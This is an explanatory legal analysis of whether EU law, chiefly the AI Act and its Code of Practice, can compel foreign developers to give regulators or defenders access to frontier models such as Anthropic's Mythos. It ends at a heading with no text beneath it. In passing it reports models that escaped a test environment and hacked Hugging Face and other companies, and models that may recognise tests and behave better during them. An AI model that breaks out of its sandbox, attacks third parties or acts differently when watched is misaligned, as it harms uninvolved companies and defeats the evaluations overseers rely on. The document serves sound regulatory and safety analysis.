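# Whether EU Law Can Compel Foreign Companies to Share Access to Frontier AI Models

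## What does access to a frontier AI model mean, and which EU laws bear on it?

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Largely because of this ability, the company did not release the model to the public and offered it only to a limited set of partners for defensive work, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). No EU body was among those partners. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing a successor model only in September, after months of negotiation.

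The delay raised the question of whether EU law can compel a foreign company to share a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most advanced models available or under development. The main law is the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, but several cybersecurity laws are also relevant. The answer depends largely on what "access" means. A regulator that wants to test a model for danger and a power company that wants to scan its own software for flaws may both ask for access to Mythos, but their legal positions are very different.

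### Four things called access

A company can share documents about a model without letting anyone use the model itself. The AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to write technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, according to the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. Firms that build products on the model also receive information about it. Something similar happened in Germany in 2026, when the federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, held talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model. The talks gave the BSI some insight into how the model works but no chance to test it directly, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Anyone who has only documents must largely trust the company's account of its own tests.

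Evaluation access lets a regulator, or experts acting for it, run the model and see what it does. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate large-scale risks, or to check whether its provider complies with the Act if the documents do not settle the matter. This access goes to Commission staff and independent experts the Commission appoints. Article 92 does not give a bank or a hospital the right to use the model. Before the Commission's powers began, Anthropic voluntarily gave outside groups, including some government organisations, access to Mythos Preview. They tested it for cyber risk, loss of control, harmful manipulation and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

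Recipients of defensive access use a model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, not to judge whether the model is safe for the public. The obvious example is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos. Many of its newer partners are companies or nonprofits that maintain code many other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Its terms for Mythos Preview restricted partners to cybersecurity work. In Europe, the likely recipients would be EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity firms and researchers, all of whom appear in the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The plan promises a "Blueprint", due in the last quarter of 2026, that will give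 companies guidance on how to grant such access but impose no new obligations on them.

Access can also mean ordinary market availability, where any customer who accepts the terms can use a model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class, for general use, with safeguards that stop everyday users from hacking infrastructure with it. On the same day it launched Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A European utility that subscribes to the public model is subject to its safeguards. These may limit how well the utility can test its own network, because looking for flaws there can involve much the same work as attacking someone else's.

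People easily confuse these meanings. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presents ENISA's testing as regulators using Article 55 of the AI Act. But Article 55 sets duties for companies, while Article 92 gives the Commission the power to request access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported in June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, so its access looks closer to the defensive kind, and it came by agreement.

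ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, are to set up a secure platform where organisations can try out models on cybersecurity tasks. The Commission states that the platform is not for checking compliance with the AI Act. Participants will use their own access keys, so the platform will be of little use to an organisation that a provider has already turned away.

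### How deep access can go

Access also varies in technical depth. In July 2026 the European Commission adopted detailed rules for its evaluations in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Article 2 lists the access the Commission may request, from a simple connection to the model up to everything the company's own employees can reach.

The simplest level of access is an application programming interface, or API, through which another program sends the model a request and receives its answer. The model stays on the company's machines. A tester can learn whether the model writes a working attack when asked, how often it refuses, and whether a cleverly worded request gets round the refusal. It is harder to learn why the model behaves as it does. When a request is refused, the model may be unable to do the task, it may be able but trained to decline, or a separate filter may have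 blocked the request before it reached the model.

A tester can give the same tasks to the ordinary version of a model and to one with the safeguards removed, to find out how capable the model is at its most dangerous and how much of that capability the safeguards hold back. Anthropic calls its own version without safeguards "helpful only" and used it for some of its risk tests on Mythos Preview. The Implementing Regulation does not list such a version by name, but it mentions internal access and allows the Commission to ask for every level of access that employees have. That would seem to cover a helpful-only version wherever staff use one.

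Source code is the program that engineers write to train the model, run it and filter its inputs and outputs. A tester can read the code to check whether the safeguards a company describes exist and at what point they operate. But the code is a poor guide to what the model can do, because the model acquires its abilities through training rather than from instructions that engineers write.

Those abilities are in the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. With the weights and enough computing power, a tester can run the model without the company's involvement, retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and study its internal activity while it works. Anthropic's researchers studied Mythos Preview's internal activity, looking among other things for signs that the model had recognised a test when its written output did not mention one. A tester with only API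 access would miss these signs, which affect how far the other results can be trusted, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Weights are also the most sensitive thing a company could hand over, because anyone who copies them has the model.

With access to the hosting infrastructure, meaning the servers and surrounding software on which the model runs, a tester can examine how the company guards the weights against theft, how it monitors users and which filters are switched on. Providers of the most advanced models must adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, and a regulator can hardly check this by sending the model questions. The Implementing Regulation also covers access to inspect and change the state of the system during an interaction. A tester could, for example, stop the model halfway through a task, alter the information it is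 working from, and watch whether its behaviour changes.

As The Next Web points out, neither the Commission nor Anthropic disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, so it is unclear what the agency's "access" covers. Results from a version with one set of safeguards may not hold for another.

### Terms and institutions

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. Under a rule of thumb in the Act's preamble, a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters (roughly, weights) and was trained at scale on a large amount of data. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

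A provider is anyone who develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name, for payment or free of charge. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The definition applies regardless of the provider's home country. Anthropic names an Irish company, Anthropic Ireland, Limited, as the provider of its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area.

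Under the AI Act, systemic risk covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model. The Act identifies these models by a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) in training, and the Commission can designate others with an equivalent impact. The Commission counts cyber offence among the risks that providers of these models must address (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

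Under the AI Act, the Commission, the EU's executive, can request access to a general-purpose model and fine the provider. The Commission's AI Office does this work. It had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which consists of member state representatives, before an evaluation. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. ENISA supports EU institutions and member states on cybersecurity, but Article 92 gives it no power of its own to request a model. The relevant national authorities are those that supervise AI systems (the products built on models) under the AI Act, and cybersecurity agencies such as the BSI.

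### The laws and their dates

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets a result that each state must pass its own law to achieve. States are sometimes late in doing so. They had until October 2024 to adopt national laws implementing NIS2, the directive on cybersecurity in critical sectors, and some had still not fully done so in January 2026, according to Linklaters' *EU to revamp cyber legislation* (2026).

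An implementing regulation is a set of binding, detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a power in a parent law, and it cannot go beyond that law. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 is based on Articles 92 and 101 of the AI Act and entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary. Providers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, or they can show compliance some other way.

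Five laws matter most for access to models.

| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based; also providers and professional users of AI systems | Duties for model providers from 2 August 2025; enforcement of those duties from 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, CRA (Regulation 2024/2847) | Mainly manufacturers of software and hardware products sold in the EU | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
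| NIS2 (Directive 2022/2555) | Organisations in 18 critical sectors, such as energy, health and transport, through national law | National laws due by 17 October 2024 |
| DORA (Regulation 2022/2554) | Financial firms; their critical technology suppliers come under EU oversight | From 17 January 2025 |
| Cybersecurity Act (Regulation 2019/881) | ENISA and national certification authorities; companies only if they seek a certificate | From June 2019; the Commission proposed a revision in January 2026 |

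The CRA applies only in part so far. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, but the main product requirements do not apply for another year. The Cybersecurity Act, by contrast, established a voluntary certification framework, according to ISC2 (2026), a professional body for cybersecurity specialists.

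Providers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. This gap mattered because Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, before enforcement began. In May, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure to receive access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the August 2026 date for enforcement against model providers, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

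## When does the AI Act apply to a model made outside the EU?

The Commission can demand access to an American or Chinese model only if the AI Act covers that model. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" or outside it. A San Francisco company with no European office therefore comes under the Act once it supplies its model to customers in the EU. This clause would not cover a Paris company that supplied its model only to Brazil.

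The Digital Omnibus, which became the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed many of the Act's rules on AI systems. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus did not change this clause, the definitions it relies on, or the rules for model providers in Articles 51 to 55.

### Placing a model on the EU market

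Article 3(9) defines placing a model on the market as its "first making available". Article 3(10) defines making available as commercial supply "for distribution or use on the Union market". Neither definition sets a minimum number of customers or requires the model to be available to the public.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these words. The examples include a first release in the EU through an API, a cloud service, a public download or a copy installed on a customer's own machines. A model built into a chatbot website or a phone app counts too. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that reads the Act differently will probably have to defend its reading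 in court.

Under recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own product and sells the product has also placed the model on the market. Otherwise, a company could sell an AI assistant across Europe and claim that it had never supplied the model inside. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in the Act's preamble. Courts use them to interpret the law, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack.

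A model can also reach the EU market as part of another company's product. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian software firm, which builds it into a program and sells that program in the EU. The European Commission would treat the model as being on the EU market from that point, with the American developer as its provider. The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The Canadian firm then becomes the model's provider. This may limit what the Commission can obtain, because a firm with only API access could hardly hand over the weights or source code.

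A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Few modifications are that large at present.

### Models still in development

Article 3(63) excludes models in "research, development or prototyping activities". Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before release, except testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.

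These exclusions allow a laboratory to experiment without first complying with the whole Act, but the European Commission still has some role during development. According to the Commission's Q&A, some duties cover what a provider does before release. They include telling the Commission that a model will reach the computation threshold, documenting how training went, and assessing risks that arise from development itself. These duties apply to models the company intends to bring to the EU market.

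The Commission also defines a single model broadly. Under its guidelines, a model begins with the large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives it its general abilities. Everything the same provider later builds on that run counts as the same model.

This matters for restricted models because a developer may sell one version with strong safeguards and keep a less restricted version for selected partners. If Anthropic's public model Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos came from the same pre-training run, and Anthropic supplies Fable 5 in the EU, then on the Commission's reading the model is already on the EU market, including the version that ordinary European customers cannot buy and probably the internal version without safeguards. Anthropic could reply that the Act's definitions depend on supply and that it never supplied those versions in the EU. The Commission's reading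 seems to fit the Act's purpose better, since otherwise a provider could keep its most dangerous version out of scope by selling a safer one. However, that reading is based on guidelines rather than an article of the Act.

### Which models pose systemic risk

The Act gives providers of covered models basic duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy. Providers have heavier duties only if their model poses systemic risk, and Article 51 sets out two ways for a model to be classified as such.

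One way a general-purpose model can be classified as posing systemic risk is by having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission, this total includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even data the developer later discards. It does not include the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the developer used to teach a smaller one (distillation). A small but very capable model may therefore stay below the threshold.

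The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria such as test results, the number of users and the tools the model can use.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks start then. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the company reached it. The Commission may learn of a model long before anyone outside the company can use it, but it does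 not gain the right to test the model by being notified.

Even this early notification duty has a geographical limit. It falls on a "provider", which the Act defines partly as one that places a model on the market. The Commission's guidance on early notification concerns companies that train a model intending to release it in the EU. A developer with no such plan would seem to owe no notice, however powerful its model.

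A provider may argue that its model does not belong in the class even though it passed the threshold. The provider must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe enough to leave the class, because it regards managing the model's risks as the purpose of the duties. Anthropic, for example, could not escape classification by pointing to the filters on its public models. If the Commission has designated a model on the basis of equivalent capabilities or impact, the provider can ask for a reassessment only after six months. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the company.

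In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS sees little realistic doubt that Mythos poses systemic risk, partly because the Act's recitals name offensive cyber capabilities as an example. CMS adds that the Commission could apparently designate the model without having evaluated it, but doubts that this would achieve much. Designation would not settle whether the Act applies to Mythos, because the stricter duties it brings fall only on a provider that places the model on the EU market.

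### A representative in the EU and a delay for older models

Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has written the technical documentation and met its other duties. It keeps the documentation for ten years after release, gives the AI Office information on reasoned request and cooperates with any action concerning the model. The AI Office can address the representative instead of the provider. A representative that has reason to believe the provider is breaching its duties must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of free and open-source models need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

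The Commission therefore has a contact in Europe, but none of the representative's listed tasks requires it to hold the model. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, points out that a representative also has no control over the copies anyone can make and share once a developer publishes the weights. Anthropic may not need a representative, because Article 54 applies only to providers from outside the EU, and Anthropic names its Irish company as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area.

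Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this to a model's whole life and defines a single model broadly, so a version released in 2026 could benefit from the delay if the company built it on the pre-training run of a model it was already selling in Europe in early 2025. A model from a new pre-training run must comply from its first day on the EU market. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would therefore get no delay unless it shared a pre-training run with a model that qualifies for it.

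### Four ways of releasing a model

The simplest case is a company that lets customers in the EU use its model through an API, an app or a cloud service. That company has placed the model on the EU market, whether or not it charges, and regardless of its nationality or where its servers are. There is no serious dispute about this, and any remaining argument is about whether the model poses systemic risk or falls under the delay for older models.

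Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to the selected partners of Project Glasswing. A model can be on the market even if only a few recipients have it, because the definition requires supply for use, not an offer to the public. CMS suggests that Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for research, testing and development before release. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thinks Glasswing probably does not count as such testing.

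That defence looks weak. Glasswing partners may report back on how well the model performs, but they mainly use it for cybersecurity work, not for research on the model itself. A company that provides a model for real work can't easily call this pre-release testing, whatever it names the version.

It is harder to determine whether the supply takes place on the EU market. If a partner's German subsidiary has its own account and its staff use the model in Munich, the model is very probably in use on the EU market. If an American parent company signs the contract and does all the scanning in the United States, the supply seems to take place there, even if the repaired software later reaches customers in Europe, because that software does not contain the model. Many multinational partners will fall between these two examples, and their status will depend on what the contract allows and where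 employees actually use the model. A developer can strengthen its case that the Act does not apply by barring use in the EU, but this would exclude European defenders.

Anthropic may have put Mythos 5 on the EU market when it gave the model to ENISA, an EU agency. If that was supply in the course of a commercial activity, the model has been on the market since then, even if nobody paid for it. Anthropic could argue that it lent the model to a public body for testing and sold nothing. That argument would be weaker if ENISA used the model to defend its own systems, as a Glasswing partner would. A developer may hesitate to help a European agency if doing so brings the full set of duties under the Act.

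A developer might refuse European customers and enforce the refusal, but a criminal in another country could still use the model to break into a hospital in Lyon. The developer has supplied nothing in the EU, so Article 2(1)(a) does not apply. CMS considers it unclear whether the Act applies, because another part of Article 2 extends it to cases "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The attack code might count as such output.

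The wording of Article 2 weighs against this argument. The output clause, Article 2(1)(c), covers providers and deployers of AI systems, meaning the products built on models, while Article 2(1)(a) names both AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The legislators named models where they wanted to include them, and did not name them in the output clause. Recital 22 further narrows the clause to output intended for use in the EU, and a developer that blocks access from Europe can show that it did not intend its output to be used there.

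One argument for wider coverage is the law's purpose. Systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public security in the EU, and an attack on a French hospital is such a harm whether or not the model was on sale in France. Another is that models usually reach users inside AI systems. An assistant that writes attack code is an AI system, so the output clause might apply to its provider as a system provider. The Act would then impose its rules for systems, which depend on how people use the product, but the duties for model providers and the Commission's power to evaluate a model under Article 92 would still not apply.

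The Digital Omnibus makes this fallback somewhat more useful to the Commission. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can order a company to provide access to an AI system if that company developed both the system and the model inside it. The AI Office can use this power only to supervise duties the Act imposes on that system, so a general fear of hacking would not be enough. As the Act is now written, a model that its developer has really kept out of the EU most likely falls outside the model rules, even if criminals use it to do damage there.

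The most disputed case is a model that only its developer uses. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Examples might include an unreleased model that runs the safety filters of a chatbot sold in Europe, or one that decides whether to close European users' accounts.

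Recital 97 contains an exception for less important internal uses, but the European Commission stated in its Q&A that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. On a broad reading, a frontier developer would therefore have to fulfil the duties even for a model that only its own staff use for office work.

There are good arguments against such a broad reading. Article 3(10) requires supply on the EU market, and a company that uses its own model does not supply it to anyone. The Commission says its guidelines should be read in line with the Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product rules. The law firm Cooley (2022) notes that, under the Blue Guide, a company that makes a product for its own use does not place it on the market. But Cooley also finds newer text in the handbook that appears to conflict with this rule, so the handbook does not settle the question.

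The exception in recital 97 qualifies a rule about developers that build their model into their own AI system and sell the system or put it into service. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include a company's own use of a system "in the Union", so it matters where the company uses the system. There is some basis for applying the rule to a developer whose engineers in Dublin work with an unreleased model every day, but it is very hard to see any if all the engineers are in California and no European product depends on the model. If the engineers are still testing the model before release, the company can also rely on the exclusion for research and development.

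The Commission's case is therefore strongest for a model used to run a service in Europe and weakest for one used only inside an American laboratory. This means its case is weak when early access might be most valuable, after a company has discovered that its model is dangerous and before it has decided whether to sell it.

### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the Act when they are supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor. It also covers systems that are not on the EU market if people in the EU use their output only for those purposes.

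The military exemption does not cover a model that also has civilian uses, because it applies only to systems that are "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24 confirms that a system supplied for both kinds of purpose stays within the Act. If a developer sells its model to European businesses and provides a special version to a defence ministry, the ministry's system may be exempt, but the model sold to businesses is still covered. The exemption also mentions only AI systems, not general-purpose models, so a developer could not easily use it to exempt the model itself.

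Defensive cybersecurity does not fit the AI Act's national security exemption well. A bank that looks for security flaws in its payment software is protecting its business and customers, even if a government regards the bank as vital to the nation. The exemption could apply if an intelligence agency used a system solely to protect secret networks.

Article 2(3) also preserves the member states' powers over national security, so France and Germany can decide how their own security services use AI. It does not protect the United States in the same way, so an American developer cannot exempt its model from the Act merely by showing that the US government considers it important to American security. A model trained solely for the Pentagon and supplied to nobody in Europe would still fall outside the Act's model rules, but only because its developer had never placed it on the EU market.

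## What must a provider already disclose about a model with systemic risk?

Once the AI Act covers a model and classifies it as posing systemic risk, the provider has duties under Articles 53 and 55, whether or not anyone suspects it of a breach. It must document the model, test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These duties can give the AI Office a great deal of information, but neither article entitles it, or any other public body, to run the model.

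### What the Act itself requires

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models. The law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026) lists what they should have ready: technical documentation, information for companies that build products on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Providers publish the summary but give the technical documentation to the authorities only on request. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk.

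On 24 August 2026, soon after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

Under Article 55(1)(a), these providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. They must document this testing, but point (a) does not require them to send each result to the AI Office or to use outside testers. Recital 114 mentions independent external testing only "as appropriate", alongside internal testing.

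Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. A provider might mitigate these risks by filtering requests or releasing the model in stages. The AI Office can ask the provider to explain how it assessed and mitigated the risks, and judge whether this was adequate, but point (b) doesn't give the Office access to the model.

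Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Of the three duties, only this one requires the provider to contact the AI Office without being asked. Article 55(1)(d) separately requires the provider to secure the model and its infrastructure.

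These provisions are short and leave unclear how much testing is enough or how fast "without undue delay" is. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice.

### A voluntary code with legal weight

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers can meet the Article 55 duties. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it, and its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter's chairs said in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

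Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories can therefore point to the Code when the AI Office asks how they comply. However, the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had breached Article 55.

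Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign, in August 2025. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

A company that has not signed the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies. According to the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025), these can include independent evaluations, extensive documentation and a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories can also expect more numerous and more detailed information requests from the Commission. The Code therefore remains a benchmark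 even for companies that reject it, though they can still dispute what the law requires on some points. Meta, for example, could argue that thorough in-house testing satisfies Article 55(1)(a), since the article does not mention outside testers.

### The safety framework and the Model Report

Each signatory must write a safety and security framework describing how it assesses and manages systemic risk across its models. The framework sets out levels of risk, usually defined by what a model can do, and the safeguards needed at each level. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, and explain whether governments influence its decisions to develop or release models.

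The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the computation threshold, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The AI Office then receives an unredacted copy within five business days. It should therefore have the framework at least a week before release, and possibly much earlier, because companies may have to notify the Commission before training begins. The company must review the framework at least every 12 months after release.

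The framework covers the company's general approach, while the Model Report covers a particular model. In the report, the company must justify its conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. The company must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks, explain how it ran the tests, compare the model's risks with and without safeguards, and describe the versions it uses or supplies. If Anthropic files a report for a public model, the AI Office could therefore learn about a more dangerous version of the same model that Anthropic reserves for selected partners.

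For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of testers' inputs and the model's outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. An official might, for instance, read a record of the model trying to break into a test network. These samples are the closest the AI Office comes under the Code to seeing the model at work. But officials cannot change the task and try again, so they still rely on the company's choice of tests.

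*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that makes a similar criticism of the wider system. Its signatories, including three civil society groups and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results.

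The company must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It may therefore submit the report on the day of release, and the Code does not require it to wait for approval. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain why the company decided to proceed and how the model changes the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the detailed test results.

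Companies must update the report when they have reason to think their justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a large gain in the model's abilities. They must finish the new assessment before releasing a changed model that requires an update. For their most capable models, they must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model is no riskier than one already assessed. They must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of completing it.

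The company may redact a Model Report only where national security laws require it to. For an American developer, these would include American laws, so the AI Office might not see the information about cyber capabilities that it most wants.

### Reporting serious incidents

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, which depend on the harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
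|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must also report if it has good reason to suspect this. Only exceptional circumstances excuse a late report. The first report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyze the cause and include the inputs and outputs that led to the incident. These reports give the AI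 Office some of the evidence an investigator would want, but they do not let it reproduce the incident on the model.

In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, its models broke out of the test environment and hacked into some of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Euronext, Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public. But Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent requests for information. According to Uuk, the Commission later wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies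 had changed in response.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act applies to models that escape a testing environment. The exclusion for research and development before release might help the companies, but Article 55(1)(b) extends to risks from development, and a break-in at another company is hard to describe as mere laboratory work.

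The Act defines a serious incident more narrowly than the Code does. Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, refers to an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" and lists the kinds of harm that count. Those harms match most of the rows in the table, but they do not include a cybersecurity breach. If hackers copy a company's files without disrupting critical infrastructure or physically damaging anything, a provider could argue that the Act does not require a report unless the theft counts as serious harm to property or breaches fundamental rights rules. Only signatories have accepted the Code's broader list. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

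The Commission has done little to settle the matter. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems does not cover reports by model providers. In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template for these providers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template helps them only once they have decided that an incident counts.

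### Outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code comes closest to requiring access for outsiders. Besides testing a model themselves before release, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators test it for systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues define these evaluators as people or organisations that do not depend on the company financially or operationally and that reach their conclusions free from its control. They must also have relevant expertise and proper information security, and agree to protect confidential information if they need to see it.

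These evaluators can receive much deeper access than ordinary customers. Where appropriate, the company must let them study the model's internal activity, read its written reasoning and use the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. The company may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's outputs without their permission, which makes it harder to train a model to do well on their tests.

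The Code allows two exceptions. Under one, a company does not need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and must not raise any materially different risk scenario. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a model like Mythos Preview should not, because its hacking abilities are well beyond those of its predecessors.

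A company may also release a model without using outside evaluators if it looked for them early and could not appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception could matter because few organisations can test a frontier model well. The European Commission notes that most of the leading testing organisations are outside the EU.

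After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models also applies. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days.

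Under Measure 7.4, the company must include any available reports from its outside pre-release evaluators in the Model Report, so the AI Office can compare their conclusions with the company's own. The company must also explain its choice of evaluator or, if it used none, show that one of the exceptions applied. It must describe the access it gave evaluators, or have them tell the AI Office directly, so officials can see whether a reassuring result came from a shallow test.

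Measure 7.4 covers only "available" reports, and the company must respect existing confidentiality obligations and the evaluators' control over publication. The reports can arrive after the model is on sale, because the interim Model Report does not have to include them.

### Does this amount to a duty to give outsiders access?

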